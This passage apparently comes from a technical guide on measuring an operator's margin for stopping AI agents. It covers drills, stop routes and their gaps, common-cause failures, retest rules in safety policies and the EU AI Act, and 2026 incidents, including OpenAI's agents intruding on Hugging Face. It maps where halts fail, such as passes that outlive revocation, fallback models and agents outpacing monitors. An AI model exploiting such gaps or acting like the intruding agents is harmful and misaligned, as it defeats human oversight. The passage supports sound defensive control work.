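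An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a real improvement, because those bugs had already got past skilled engineers, but the other two thirds would still have got through. Claude may also overlook the same kind of error when it reviews code as when it writes it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several protections together.

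When AI writes the code, people may no longer know what has changed. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. This is a concern even if AI-written code is no worse than human code. Many of Anthropic's staff now consider it about as good, and an AI reviewer might find faults in shutdown software that people had missed.

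Anthropic's figures do not separate monitoring and shutdown code from other code, but an operator should. If 2 percent of 640 weekly changes affect that code, people would have about 13 to review each week, few enough to read in full. The operator can deny the AI system permission to edit this code, so that a person has to approve every change.

Capacity can also decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe how organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong and how operators' understanding falls behind as a system changes. They recommend regular audits and management-of-change procedures, which aim to stop changes from introducing new weaknesses. At the invoice company, an audit would repeat the timed drill with the payment queue even if the model had not changed. Barrett and colleagues' analysis leaves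 out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify their own training or architecture, so it helps less with some of the changes that are hardest to follow.

### Forbid the change, retest after it, or hold an allowance

An operator can forbid some changes outright. Stix and colleagues recommend the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. Forbidding a change means losing its benefits, which may include security fixes as well as better performance. A ban fails when someone else controls the change, such as a provider that retires the old model or a bank that shortens its payment queue. It also fails if it is only a written rule that a busy employee can ignore.

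Retesting lets the company accept a change once it knows the effect. This takes testers' time and delays the change, because the company should try the new configuration on a copy of the payment queue before using it on real payments. If it tests only after the change goes live, the margin is unknown until the results arrive. Retesting fails when nobody reports a change, or when each change looks too small to matter. Ten successive increases of 7 percent nearly double demand, because 1.07<sup>10</sup> is about 1.97, but none would trigger a rule that requires a new test at 10 percent. So the rule should compare each configuration with the last one tested, not with the previous one.

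An allowance is capacity that the operator reserves for future changes, much as reactor engineers subtract the reactivity that a core will gain during its fuel cycle. If the company expects demand to rise from 50 to 80 before the next test, it needs capacity for 80 plus the required margin. It must pay for extra clerks or accept a lower cap on payments, even in months when nothing changes. The allowance fails if the change is larger than expected or of a different kind. For example, capacity for 30 more payments doesn't help if the system sends an email that nobody can recall.

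The choice between forbidding a change, testing it first and allowing for it in the margin depends mostly on whether the operator controls the change and would notice it. The company should forbid the agent to edit the stopping equipment or its own limits, because a single edit could remove the whole margin. New model versions, tools and connections are added on known dates, so the company can test them first. Growing memory, rising workloads and fading staff skills have no set date, so the margin needs an allowance for them. The size of that allowance limits how long the company can wait before testing again.

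### How long an allowance lasts

Suppose demand doubles every D months and capacity starts at m times demand. After t months, demand has grown by a factor of 2<sup>t/D</sup>. The margin reaches zero when this factor equals m, so

t = D × log₂(m).

| Capacity at the start | Demand doubles every 4 months | Demand doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times demand | 1.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 times demand | 4 months | 7 months |
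| 4 times demand | 8 months | 14 months |

Doubling the capacity adds only one more doubling period. If D is 4, a company that goes from two clerks to four, and later to eight, gains four months each time, while its wage bill doubles.

The margin disappears at these times, so the retest has to come earlier. With a capacity of 100, a demand of 50 and a required margin of 20, demand may rise only to 80. That takes 4 × log₂(1.6), or about 2.7 months. If a test takes three weeks, the company should begin the next one about two months after the last.

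Falling capacity shortens the interval further. If capacity halves every H months, the time until the margin is gone becomes

t = log₂(m) / (1/D + 1/H).

With m = 2, D = 4 and H = 12, the margin lasts 3 months instead of 4.

The values of 4 and 7 months come from Anthropic, which reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours.

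Each of those figures is for a different model, so the trend illustrates replacement by a new version, not drift within one system. It doesn't show that a copy of Opus 3 in service since 2024 can now do longer tasks. Task length also differs from stopping demand, and the two may grow at different rates.

Replacing a model can also cause a sudden jump. An operator who switched from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 would go from an hour and a half to 12 hours within a single day, an eightfold increase. If demand rose in proportion, a system with twice the capacity it needed would have a negative margin as soon as the new model started. The formula can help an operator plan when to have staff and tests ready, but each new version needs its own test before it goes live.

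For drift within one system, the operator can measure D directly. If the invoice agent's peak queue grows by 8 percent a month, from 25 instructions to 27 and then 29, demand doubles in about nine months. That estimate holds only while growth stays at that rate, so the company should recalculate it as new figures come in.

### Retest triggers in developers' safety policies

AI developers have used similar rules to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model met that description if its results on automated tests in risky fields corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

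The other trigger was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and improvements in elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. If neither trigger applied, a model needed no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment.

Under this trigger, a model could improve by almost a factor of four without a full assessment, so the previous assessment had to leave at least that much room below the danger threshold. The policy therefore required models to be "sufficiently far" below the thresholds. Using the calendar trigger to retest stopping capacity would require a similar allowance. If demand doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold in six, so an operator who retested on that schedule would need to start with at least 2.8 times the capacity initially required. Both triggers concerned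 what the model could do, so a loss of stopping capacity would not have set off either one.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on Risk Reports, which assess models' capabilities, threats and safeguards together, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems are safe instead of meeting fixed safety levels. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

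According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to a Risk Report every three to six months but describes the roadmap's goals as "no hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, the person who led the policy's rewrite defends it partly by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

The new approach has an advantage for a control margin, because a report that covers safeguards could record that one of them has weakened. But scheduled reports can't capture every change as it happens. If demand doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six, so an operator can't rely on the latest report alone.

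### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

European law requires another assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

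The Act then treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* is slightly broader, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. It also makes an allowance, in the sense used above, by exempting changes that occur as a system continues to learn in use, as long as the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance.

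The definition wouldn't help the invoice company. Paying suppliers isn't among the Act's high-risk areas, so the company could let its agent release payments without triggering the rule. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so it makes a better test. Suppose it produces a list that staff review the next day, and the employer then gives it an email tool to send rejections itself.

If the provider didn't plan for the tool, this is probably a substantial modification. CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include extra functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. Human oversight is one of the requirements, and staff can't recall a rejection once the agent has sent it. The system's purpose may also have changed, from advising staff to deciding for them. The employer would take on the provider's legal duties, including the new assessment,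 because it added the tool. EU product guidance that CERRE cites says there is no need to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

But if the provider had included the email tool in the original assessment, adding it later would not be a substantial modification, even though it would reduce the margin just as much. With a halt that takes 10 minutes, the tool cuts the employer's margin from most of a day to −10 minutes. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, so a provider could plan for many tools at the start and avoid reassessment later. That is reasonable only if the original assessment tested the system with all those tools switched on.

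The definition also covers changes to an AI system, so it poorly fits changes in the system's surroundings. If the employer reassigns the only person who can halt the agent, the software stays the same. CERRE suggests that official guidance include changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance, which would partly close this gap.

A further problem is that general-purpose agents often have no initial assessment to compare changes with. CERRE warns that an agent with new tools might begin doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should, and that the Act's rules are not well suited to this. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, would treat linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify a group of agents, but it wouldn't establish when a change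 to one agent is a substantial change to the group.

The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A specification can set a stricter rule now by requiring a new test before any change, planned or unplanned, that could shorten the time to harm or lengthen the stopping time.

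## Measuring the capacity to stop

Stopping time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to a confirmed halt. It has four stages: someone or something detects the trouble, a person decides on a halt, the stop routes act, and someone confirms that nothing is still running. Operators tend to know how long the third stage takes, because they can press the button and watch. The other stages can take far longer, and a company that has never timed them doesn't know its stopping capacity. The figures for the invoice company are again invented.

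### Timing the four stages

To time detection, a tester plants a known fault, such as a payment to an account that belongs to no supplier, in a copy of the payment queue. The clock starts when the fault appears and stops when an alarm reaches a person who can respond. An unread log entry doesn't count. If a monitor checks the queue every 15 minutes and each check takes 2 minutes, a fault can go undetected for up to 17 minutes, and for 9.5 on average. If nobody notices the fault, the tester should record the drill as a failure, because leaving it out would make the results look better than they are.

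The deciding stage runs from the alarm to the order to halt. It includes checking that the alarm is real, finding the person with authority and persuading them. An announced drill measures little of this, because the person with authority, such as the finance director, will be waiting by the phone.

Acting time runs from the order to stop until the last necessary stop route takes effect. If revoking a credential takes one minute and clearing the bank's queue takes five, two people working at the same time need five minutes, while one person doing one task after the other needs six.

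Confirming that an agent has stopped requires evidence from outside the agent, such as the bank's own list of pending payments. A status page may show only that the agent received the command. The observer also has to wait long enough to notice a restart. If the harness retries failed jobs every five minutes, three minutes without activity don't show that the agent has stopped for good.

Three unannounced drills might produce these times, in minutes:

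| Drill | Detecting | Deciding | Acting | Confirming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Friday afternoon | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Saturday night | 4 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| Slowest time for each stage | 6 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 27 |

The average total is about 17 minutes and the slowest is 24. The last row gives the most cautious figure, 27 minutes, which is reasonable to use because a slow detection and a slow decision could happen on the same night. If the bank releases payments after 30 minutes, that figure leaves the company 3 minutes to spare, compared with 13 using the average.

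### A valid stop that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues used three methods from systems safety to study how such delays could arise at a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They decided against estimating probabilities because there is no established way to break loss of control into measurable steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. They also rejected methods that trace an accident to a broken part, because a stop can fail even when every part works.

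| Method | What the researchers examined | A result that bears on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis | Whether published safety frameworks and laws describe complete chains of control | Some powers, including the power to pause, have no named holder |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | How each command could be missing, wrong or badly timed | A correct kill command can arrive after the harm |
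| Functional Resonance Analysis Method | How ordinary variation in people's work could add up | Safeguards can weaken together although nothing has failed |

The second method produced about 250 scenarios, which the researchers sorted into roughly 30 types. A language model helped to generate and sort them, so the list may have gaps. The causes of a late kill command include slow approvals, queued warnings, warnings buried in routine data, and automated systems that have already picked up the harmful output.

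Each stage of the company's monitoring, which the researchers pieced together from publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, adds time. An AI monitor reads the agent's sessions, other software filters and summarises the results, and people look at a few dozen cases a week. Where the sources give a figure, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends.

Half an hour is quick for a human reviewer, but an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in that time. When that half hour starts matters even more. Suppose the agent works for four hours without a break and does something harmful ten minutes in. If monitoring begins only when the run ends, a person sees the case 4 hours and 20 minutes after the harmful action. By then, other staff may already have accepted the code. If the company also adopted OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, the two delays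 could add up to an hour, plus the length of the run.

If the agent is faster than its overseers, Carlucci and colleagues propose that the company slow it down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. Holding back output lengthens the time to harm, which helps the margin as much as shortening the stopping time would.

The deciding stage has a different weakness, which is that the public record doesn't say who holds some of the powers. The record is fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but the researchers found no named holder for the powers to pause, to set what a model may access, to assess catastrophic risk, or to report incidents. It gives an executive the authority to approve temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but gives nobody a matching authority to withdraw it.

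An operator can test its own arrangements by asking whoever is on duty at night to name the person who can order a halt, and then to phone them. If finding the name takes 20 minutes, those minutes count toward the stopping time.

### What each stop route reaches

No single route produces a halt by itself, so the specification should list what each one leaves running.

| Stop route | What it reaches | What it can leave running |
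|---|---|---|
| End the process | One copy of the agent | Programs that the copy started, scheduled jobs, other copies |
| Revoke credentials | Every use of an account, from any machine | Temporary passes issued earlier, other accounts, the agent itself |
| Cut the network | Traffic to and from the chosen machines | Work on those machines, requests that have already left |
| Close the model account | Every harness that uses the account | The harness, which may switch to another model |
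| Cancel at the receiving system | Work accepted but not yet carried out | The agent, which may submit more |
| Cut the power | Everything on the affected machines | Copies elsewhere, machines with a backup supply |

Revoking credentials can take longer to stop an agent than it appears. Many systems exchange a password for a temporary pass, which may keep working after someone revokes the password. If passes last 60 minutes, an administrator can finish the task in one minute while the agent keeps its access for up to an hour. The tester should therefore record when the service first refuses a request, rather than when the administrator revokes the password. Reducing the life of a pass to five minutes would shorten the stopping time more than helping the administrator work faster.

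In several of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios, an operator sends a command correctly but it has no effect. The agent may have moved to a different machine since the operator last looked, or the command may reach the wrong copy. In an orderly shutdown, the program saves its work and closes itself, so an unresponsive program can delay the shutdown indefinitely. An operator can set a time limit, such as 30 seconds, after which the server ends the program by force.

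Forcing a program to stop can create new problems, such as locked files that prevent the clerks from opening the list of payments they need to cancel.

The order in which the company uses these routes therefore matters. If the clerks cancel payments with the agent's bank credential, revoking it first locks them out too. With separate credentials, the company can immediately block new instructions from the agent, then clear the queue, then end the processes. Cutting the power comes last unless the other routes fail.

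### Two stops in 2026

The US government's order to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to a stop that outsiders could partly time. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to say it had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

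Accounts of what happened next differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Digital Today, citing Politico, describes a request to withdraw the models within 24 hours. It adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the administration's call after about 75 minutes.

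The acting stage is clearer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 pm and ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script received an answer just before 9:58 and an error at 9:59.

His access therefore ended about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. The technical work took at most that long, because Axios reports that Anthropic was still talking to the administration after learning of the planned controls. Deciding took most of a day, so a faster switch would have shortened the episode only slightly.

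Willison's script is a good model for the confirming stage. It ran outside the company, used the service as a customer would, and recorded the time of the cut-off to within about a minute. It tested only one account, though, so an operator would want similar checks from several customers, regions and cloud platforms.

The withdrawal stopped two models, but not the agents using them. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) reproduces a notice that Notion, a maker of workplace software, issued at 11:04 pm Eastern that night. Notion had disabled Fable 5, and customers' agents set to use it would run on Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

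That was a sensible way to comply, since the order did not cover Opus 4.8. But if the problem had been an agent's instructions or tools, the agent would have kept running on a different model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that companies review model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings for any remaining references to the withdrawn models. An operator can check the same settings to find out which model, if any, an agent would switch to if its own became unavailable.

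The stop also cut off many more people than the order required, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Restoring access took longer than removing it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and the controls ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and cloud platforms were to follow.

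A route that stops many things at once is disruptive, which gives people a reason to delay using it. The specification should record how fast each route works and the smallest thing it can stop. At the invoice company, an employee who can block one suspicious supplier account may do so within a minute, but if her only option on payday is to stop all payments, she will probably call the finance director first.

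In the July incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, the victim acted before the operator, OpenAI, knew anything was wrong. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

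Hugging Face could protect its own servers, but it could not end processes on OpenAI's. OpenAI could, but did not know it needed to do so to stop this attack. If the first detectable sign came on the first day of the attack, OpenAI's stopping time was at least nine days, however fast its kill command works. The agents may have finished earlier, but nobody could confirm that they had stopped before knowing whose they were.

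An operator can prepare for this by making its agents easy to trace. The invoice company could give the bank a phone number that someone answers at night and, as a drill, ask the bank to call it about an odd payment. The time until the caller reaches a person who can stop the agent counts as part of the detecting stage.

Perez points out that neither stop relied on a dedicated system of AI law. The government used export controls, and Hugging Face used its own defences. A company that expects an outside authority to order a halt therefore can't assume that the authority has a tested procedure for doing so.

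### How much a run of successful drills proves

A stop can be fast and still unreliable. To measure reliability, the company first has to define failure, and a halt that arrives after the deadline should count as one. As with clean test runs of a model, a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. After n successful drills, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is the solution of

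(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

For 60 drills this gives 4.9 percent, so a company with no failures in 60 attempts might still fail about once in 20. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 successful drills. One failure in 60 raises the limit to 7.7 percent, and the company would then need 33 more successful drills in a row to get back to 5 percent.

At one drill a week, 60 drills take more than a year and 300 take nearly six years. The agent, the staff and the bank's systems will all have changed by then, so the early results may describe a different configuration. The calculation holds only if the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. Sixty drills on weekday mornings with the same experienced clerk would mostly measure how that clerk performs under those conditions.

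Splitting the drills by stage makes it easier to collect enough results. Software can revoke a test credential every night and check that the bank refuses it, which produces 300 results in ten months. Drills that involve waking the finance director will be less frequent. Suppose the software passes all 300 of its tests and the people pass all 60 of theirs. The upper limits on their failure rates are then 1.0 and 4.9 percent, so the chance that at least one part fails is no more than about 6 percent. Since each limit holds with 95 percent confidence, the company can claim only 90 percent confidence in the combined limit.

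### Failures with a shared cause

If two stop routes each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01 percent. But routes often depend on the same login system, power supply or member of staff, so a common-cause failure can disable both.

Reliability engineers often use a simple model of this, in which a fraction β of each route's failures comes from a cause that disables every route. For two routes that each fail with probability p, the chance of losing both is

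βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two routes for halting a system each fail 1 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of each route's failures instead come from a shared cause, that cause disables both routes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 percent of the time, and independent failures coincide another 0.009², or about 0.008 percent, of the time. The total is roughly 0.11 percent, 11 times the figure for fully independent routes.

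| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two routes fail | All of three routes fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

With a 10 percent share, adding a third route hardly changes the result. Halving the share to 5 percent would lower the two-route figure to 0.06 percent, so the company gains more by giving one route its own login than by adding a third route that uses the same login.

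The 10 percent figure is an illustration, as there appears to be no published estimate for the stop routes of AI systems. Drills are a poor way to obtain one, since it would take about 2,800 drills without a double failure to support a double-failure rate of 0.11 percent. It is more practical to trace what each route needs to work, including accounts, networks, software, electricity and people, and look for anything that more than one route depends on.

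*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system behave as people intend. If ten techniques each failed a tenth of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincided perfectly, all ten would fail together a tenth of the time, no better than one technique alone.

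To see which description is closer, they checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability, deceptive models, and collusion between AI systems. The three easiest techniques to adopt, which train a model on feedback from people or other models, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalized from its training in dangerous ways.

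These are the researchers' judgements, not measured failure rates, and they call the analysis exploratory. For iterated amplification, they describe a risk of deception and collusion in the text but omit it from the summary table. They also set aside monitoring and other controls that work after training, so the results don't directly cover credentials or power switches. The results are still a further reason to leave a model's good behaviour out of worst-case capacity, because several techniques for producing it could fail at once.

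Dung and Mai also argue that a technique that fails more often can be more useful if it fails for different reasons. The same applies to stop routes. Suppose the invoice company already has a route that fails 1 percent of the time. It can add another that also fails 1 percent of the time but shares half of its failures with the first, or one that fails 5 percent of the time independently. The combined failure rate is about 0.5 percent with the first option and 0.05 percent with the second, so the less reliable route reduces it ten times further.

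Using AI for several parts of the stopping equipment may give them a shared cause of failure that is hard to see. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested whether separately produced programs fail independently. They had five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, write 48 programs to one specification, and found substantial common-mode failure. The experiment covered ordinary software, not shutdown tools. Still, if one model writes both the invoice company's monitor and its cancellation program, the company shouldn't treat them as independent just because they are separate programs.

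Routes that start out independent may not stay that way. Carlucci and colleagues' third method represents work with a coding agent as six linked activities, and one of them, setting policies and permissions, affects four of the others. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but staff make them all under the same pressures, such as the need to be productive and fatigue from false alarms, so the safeguards weaken together.

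Reviewers can also lose their independence from the agent. They read the agent's explanation along with its code, and may check whether the two match instead of looking for errors. As the agent writes more of the tests and documentation, its mistakes can become part of the standard people use to judge its later work.

No one has confirmed these patterns at a real company, either. The method assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades controls. Between drills, an operator can check for ordinary drift by tracking the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of work per reviewer.

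### Drills with the best route removed

Because the company doesn't know how often its routes will fail together, it should also test whether it can halt the agent after losing one. The tester removes the best route, even if it has never failed, just as the reactor rule leaves out the most effective control rod. The tester then measures how long the remaining routes take to halt the agent.

Suppose the company has three ways to prevent new payments. Revoking the bank credential takes 2 minutes, disconnecting the server from the network takes 6, and having the building's caretaker cut the power takes 25. If the credential can't be revoked, the company needs 6 minutes. But staff revoke the credential and disconnect the server through the same login system. If that system fails, only cutting the power is left, so the result of the test is 25 minutes. A separate emergency account for the network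 would bring the result back to 6 minutes.

The tester shouldn't announce which route is missing. In a real failure, staff may spend five minutes trying the credential screen before they realize it isn't working and turn to the network, so the halt takes 11 minutes instead of 6. Starting both routes at once would avoid that delay. Someone outside the team should keep the time, since the people under test may be tempted to start the clock late.

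The company needs a separate test for the payments already in the bank's queue, because none of those three routes affects them. If the clerks can cancel payments only through the bank's website, the company fails when the test removes that route, however quickly it disconnects the agent. An agreed telephone line would be a slower backup. A clerk who can cancel 20 payments online in the time available might manage 8 by phone. Two clerks could then cancel 16, so a cap of 20 pending payments would be four too high.

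The test should also cover the people who order the halt. If only the finance director can order one, the tester should run a drill in which she can't be reached. Unless a deputy has the authority and knows it, the clerks will still be waiting for her when the bank releases the payments.

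## Calculating the margin

The margin in minutes is the time to harm minus the stopping time. A margin could also be expressed as the number of spare stop routes, the chance that a stop fails, or a comparison of the system's abilities with those of its overseers. No published proposal appears to quantify a shutdown margin for AI, though several come close. The figures in the examples below are invented.

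### Proposals that come close

The most direct approach is to set a SAFE AI Operating Point, a limit on capability and autonomy beyond which people can't keep effective control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on this limit, which it calls the capability boundary, by adding an accessibility boundary that sets who may have each level of capability below the limit and on what terms. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets the same access, so the capability boundary is the only protection left.

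The distance between a system and its limit would be a margin if both could be measured on the same scale. A combined limit on capability and autonomy could also rule out systems that are easy to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. It gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be highly autonomous and intelligent but pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it can only drive.

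Other work sets requirements for control without giving a way to measure the margin. *Position* (2026) defines a "Controllable AI System" as one that higher-priority signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect while it runs, and that otherwise works normally. Carlucci and colleagues derive a rule that safeguards must always "match or exceed" the model's actual capabilities and autonomy, which a system with a margin of zero would satisfy.

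*The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for governing AI agents in companies, does compare capacity with demand. Its unit is entropy, which measures in bits how varied or unpredictable something is. The condition is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. In practice, a company would calculate the agents' peak variety, then narrow what they can do or strengthen the overseers until no gap remains. Any remaining gap would block deployment.

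As written, though, the inequality can't reveal a gap, because its right-hand side is, by the standard definitions, the information that O and A share, which can never exceed H(O). Even an overseer who pressed buttons at random would satisfy it. A usable version would replace H(A|O) with the amount of unmanaged variety that the company can tolerate. If agents can behave in 1,024 equally likely ways (10 bits), the company tolerates 2 bits, and its overseers have 64 distinct responses (6 bits), the margin is 6 − (10 − 2) = −2 bits. Even this version ignores speed and damage. For example, an agent that always empties the company's account has an entropy of zero.

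### Two attempts to treat control as a quantity

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does include a subtraction after all, alongside its account of intervention capacity. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, who wrote it, call the result the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t).

C<sub>AI</sub> is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C<sub>control</sub> is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap, C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>, is the negative of a control margin.

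The Sienickis offer it as shorthand, because neither term has an agreed measure. They warn that rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable.

Even if capability and control were measured on a common scale, the direction in which the gap between them changes would not show whether control is adequate. If capability rose from 40 to 60 while control rose from 100 to 110, the gap (capability minus control) would rise from −60 to −50, but control would still be well above capability. If capability stayed at 120 and control at 100, the gap would not change, and the system would be inadequately controlled throughout.

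Their narrower quantity, intervention capacity, is a function of six factors, but they specify neither the function nor a scale. An operator can still measure close proxies for most of the factors.

| Factor | What an operator could measure | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to locate the process | Minutes from an alarm to a list of the machines and accounts involved | Activity on systems nobody thought to check |
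| Observability | Share of planted faults that raise an alarm | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Effective authority | Minutes until someone entitled to order a halt does so | Whether that person would hesitate in a real emergency |
| Ability to isolate or interrupt | Minutes for each stop route to take effect | Routes the system could interfere with |
| Dependence on the system | Cost of each hour of a halt | How much that cost delays a decision |
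| Independent fallback | Share of normal work that staff can do without the system | Whether the fallback survives the same incident |

Three of these factors (locating the process, authority and the ability to interrupt) can be expressed in minutes, so they count toward the stopping time. The function that combines the factors is named but not defined, so it doesn't establish, for example, whether a better fallback can make up for a monitor that misses half of all faults. The same factor can also either help or hinder a halt. The Sienickis note that redundancy can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but that extra copies of the hazardous process make it harder to interrupt.

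*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) gives exact formulas for generality, capability and control in a very small world. An agent moves around a grid towards a goal and must avoid pits, which it can't leave. The difficulty of a grid is one minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal. Capability is the area under the curve of an agent's success rate against difficulty, and generality depends on how steeply that curve falls.

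Suppose one agent solves every grid up to difficulty 0.6 and none above it, while another succeeds 60 percent of the time at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 0.6. The first agent counts as more general because it never fails an easy task.

Control is the opposite of variability:

C = E[H<sub>max</sub> − H],

where H is the entropy of the cells the agent is expected to visit and H<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible value. The average covers only grids where the agent's chance of success is above a chosen threshold. On a grid of 16 cells, H<sub>max</sub> is 4 bits. An agent that divides its time equally among four cells has an entropy of 2 bits, so its control is 2 bits as well.

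The grid measure quantifies the agent's control over its own behaviour, not anyone's power to stop it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites management research that defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which is the sense a halt requires. An agent that always took the same path to its goal and that nobody could interrupt would score highly on the grid measure but would not be under control by this definition.

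Burden and Hernández-Orallo also argue that more control means less risk, because a less variable agent strays into pits less often. This is plausible as a tendency but not always true. Suppose one agent alternates between two safe routes of four cells each, and another always takes a single four-cell route but spends 5 percent of its time stuck in a pit. The safe agent's entropy is 3 bits and the risky agent's is about 2.2, so the risky agent has more control. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that deliberate behaviour gives no assurance of safety when the agent's aims are wrong.

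The researchers can measure all their terms in the grid because they know every cell and can run a random agent for comparison. For an agent that sends emails and writes code, nobody has a complete list of states, and it's unclear what would count as a random agent.

### Four candidate measures

A specification writer can choose among four measures, each of which needs different data.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
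|---|---|---|
| Time | Time to harm − stopping time | Timed drills, and tests of how fast the system can cause each harm |
| Redundancy | Fewest separate causes that can prevent a timely halt, minus one | A map of what each stop route depends on, and drills with routes removed |
| Probability of a failed stop | 1 − P(detected) × P(halted in time, if detected) | Repeated trials for each kind of harm |
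| Capability gap | Overseer's rating − system's rating | Many contests between overseers and systems of different strengths |

A margin measured in time is the easiest to interpret, and site security uses the same comparison to decide whether detection is timely. But a time margin is misleading when a harmful act comes without warning. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an irreversible act as an instantaneous event whose probability depends only on which actions the agent can take. The controller learns of the act only as it happens, so it can't react in time to prevent it.

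For such an act, the time to harm is zero when measured from the first detectable sign, so a 20-minute stopping time gives a margin of −20 minutes. Measuring from launch instead would give a misleading margin. If the act has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any hour, the average wait is 1,000 hours, and subtracting the stopping time leaves more than 999 hours. But the act has a 51 percent chance of happening within 30 days, and the stop will come too late unless someone happens to halt the agent beforehand. Even a one-second stopping time would leave the correct margin negative, so the remedy is to remove the agent's ability to take the action.

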